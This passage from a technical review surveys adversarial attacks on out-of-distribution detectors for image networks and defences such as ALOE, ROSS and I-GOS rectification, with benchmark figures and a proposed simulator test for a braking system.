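Detectors that don't use saliency maps are vulnerable too. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks that make an unfamiliar object pass as familiar, so that a classifier might treat a mailbox as a stop sign, from attacks that make the detector reject a real stop sign. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range raised the false positive rate of outlier exposure by 95.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

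Their defence, ALOE, trains the network on images altered to be as difficult as possible. It searches for the small change to each familiar image that most lowers the probability of the right label, and trains the network to give that label anyway. It also takes images from a separate collection of outliers, searches for the change that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the labels. Under attack, ALOE improved the AUROC by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100. They also tested it on traffic signs.

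Detectors remained vulnerable to attack after ALOE. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, found that no earlier detector in their comparison had an AUROC above 50% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Their method adds a layer that pulls slightly disturbed features back towards a fixed point, with separate points for familiar and unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, it raised the AUROC under attack from 37.8% to 80.1%. The method first requires adversarial training of a classifier, so it can't simply be added to an existing driving network.

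Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an existing detector's score for each. It then takes the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $d$, which measures how much the scores vary. In their convention, a high score means a familiar image:

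$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

The threshold $t$ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed. Suppose $t = 0.6$, the median is $m = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. The final score is 1.2 if the scores vary by $d = 0.05$, and 2.4 if they vary by only 0.01. If an image's median is below the threshold, stability does not raise its final score.

The table shows the AUROC of the softmax detector on CIFAR-10 when attackers raise the scores of unfamiliar images:

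| Largest change per pixel | Softmax alone | Softmax with ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 57.81 | 77.65 |
| 4/255 | 25.06 | 69.98 |
| 8/255 | 3.76 | 52.65 |

At the largest change, ROSS improves the detector from almost always wrong to close to chance, with an FPR95 still about 90%.

The protection lowers accuracy on untouched images. With GEN as the underlying score, a low noise level gives an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under the strongest one. The level that Stoica and colleagues recommend gives 84.7% and 54.3%. Computing time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 ms per image, since one graphics card can process the copies together.

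ROSS relies on scores being less stable on unfamiliar images, much as saliency-map monitors rely on maps being more scattered. This held on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a detector that used only instability had average AUROCs of 34% and 38%, so unfamiliar images usually had the more stable scores. Most of the benefit on those datasets must therefore come from taking the median. A monitor built on the disorder of saliency maps needs a similar check, on every new network and dataset, that unfamiliar images do produce more scattered maps.

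### Using I-GOS to correct tampered images

A saliency map can also help correct a tampered image. In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (2022), Kao, Chen and colleagues used I-GOS to find the pixels that supported the wrong label and replaced them with blurred ones. They removed both penalties from the I-GOS objective because those favour small, smooth regions, whereas the altered pixels may lie anywhere. The search stops once the probability of the wrong label has fallen far enough, and the network then classifies the corrected image.

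The table shows the range of accuracy over seven attacks, in percent. The autoencoder is the strongest of their four simple baselines overall.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | I-GOS | I-GOS after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50–76 | 85–97 | 88–97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29–73 | 47–87 | 42–94 |
| 15 ImageNet classes | 64–71 | 50–87 | 73–98 |

I-GOS clearly beat the autoencoder on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet classes, I-GOS without compression lost to the autoencoder on three of the seven attacks, and only the version with compression won on all seven. The ImageNet percentages for I-GOS are mostly consistent with samples of 23 to 29 images per attack, so differences of a few points mean little. Versions based on Grad-CAM did no better than the baselines.

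These results suggest that an I-GOS map can remain useful when an attack targets only the classifier, since the map then shows which pixels produced the wrong answer. But Kao and colleagues assume a perfect detector has already found the tampered images. Their attackers know everything about the classifier but do not target the correction step.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A defence can look strong because nobody designed an attack against it. Stoica and colleagues aimed most of their attacks at the underlying score, but they also attacked ROSS itself, using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255. That attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher.

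The saliency-based driving detectors lack a comparable result. Cai and Koutsoukos left attacks on the detector to future work, and ThirdEye was tested on failures caused by weather and faulty networks. Among image classifiers, Schwinn and colleagues included attacks adapted to their gradient analysis, but the scores from that analysis require several classes, so they don't transfer to a network that outputs one distance.

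In the braking system, an attacker would have to make the distance estimate wrong while keeping the weighted score low. The weighting could make this harder, because the attacker must control the map as well as the output, or easier, because changing the map is another way to lower the score. A simulator test could compare the plain and weighted detectors by measuring how large a change the attacker needs and how far off the distance estimate gets before each detector raises an alarm.
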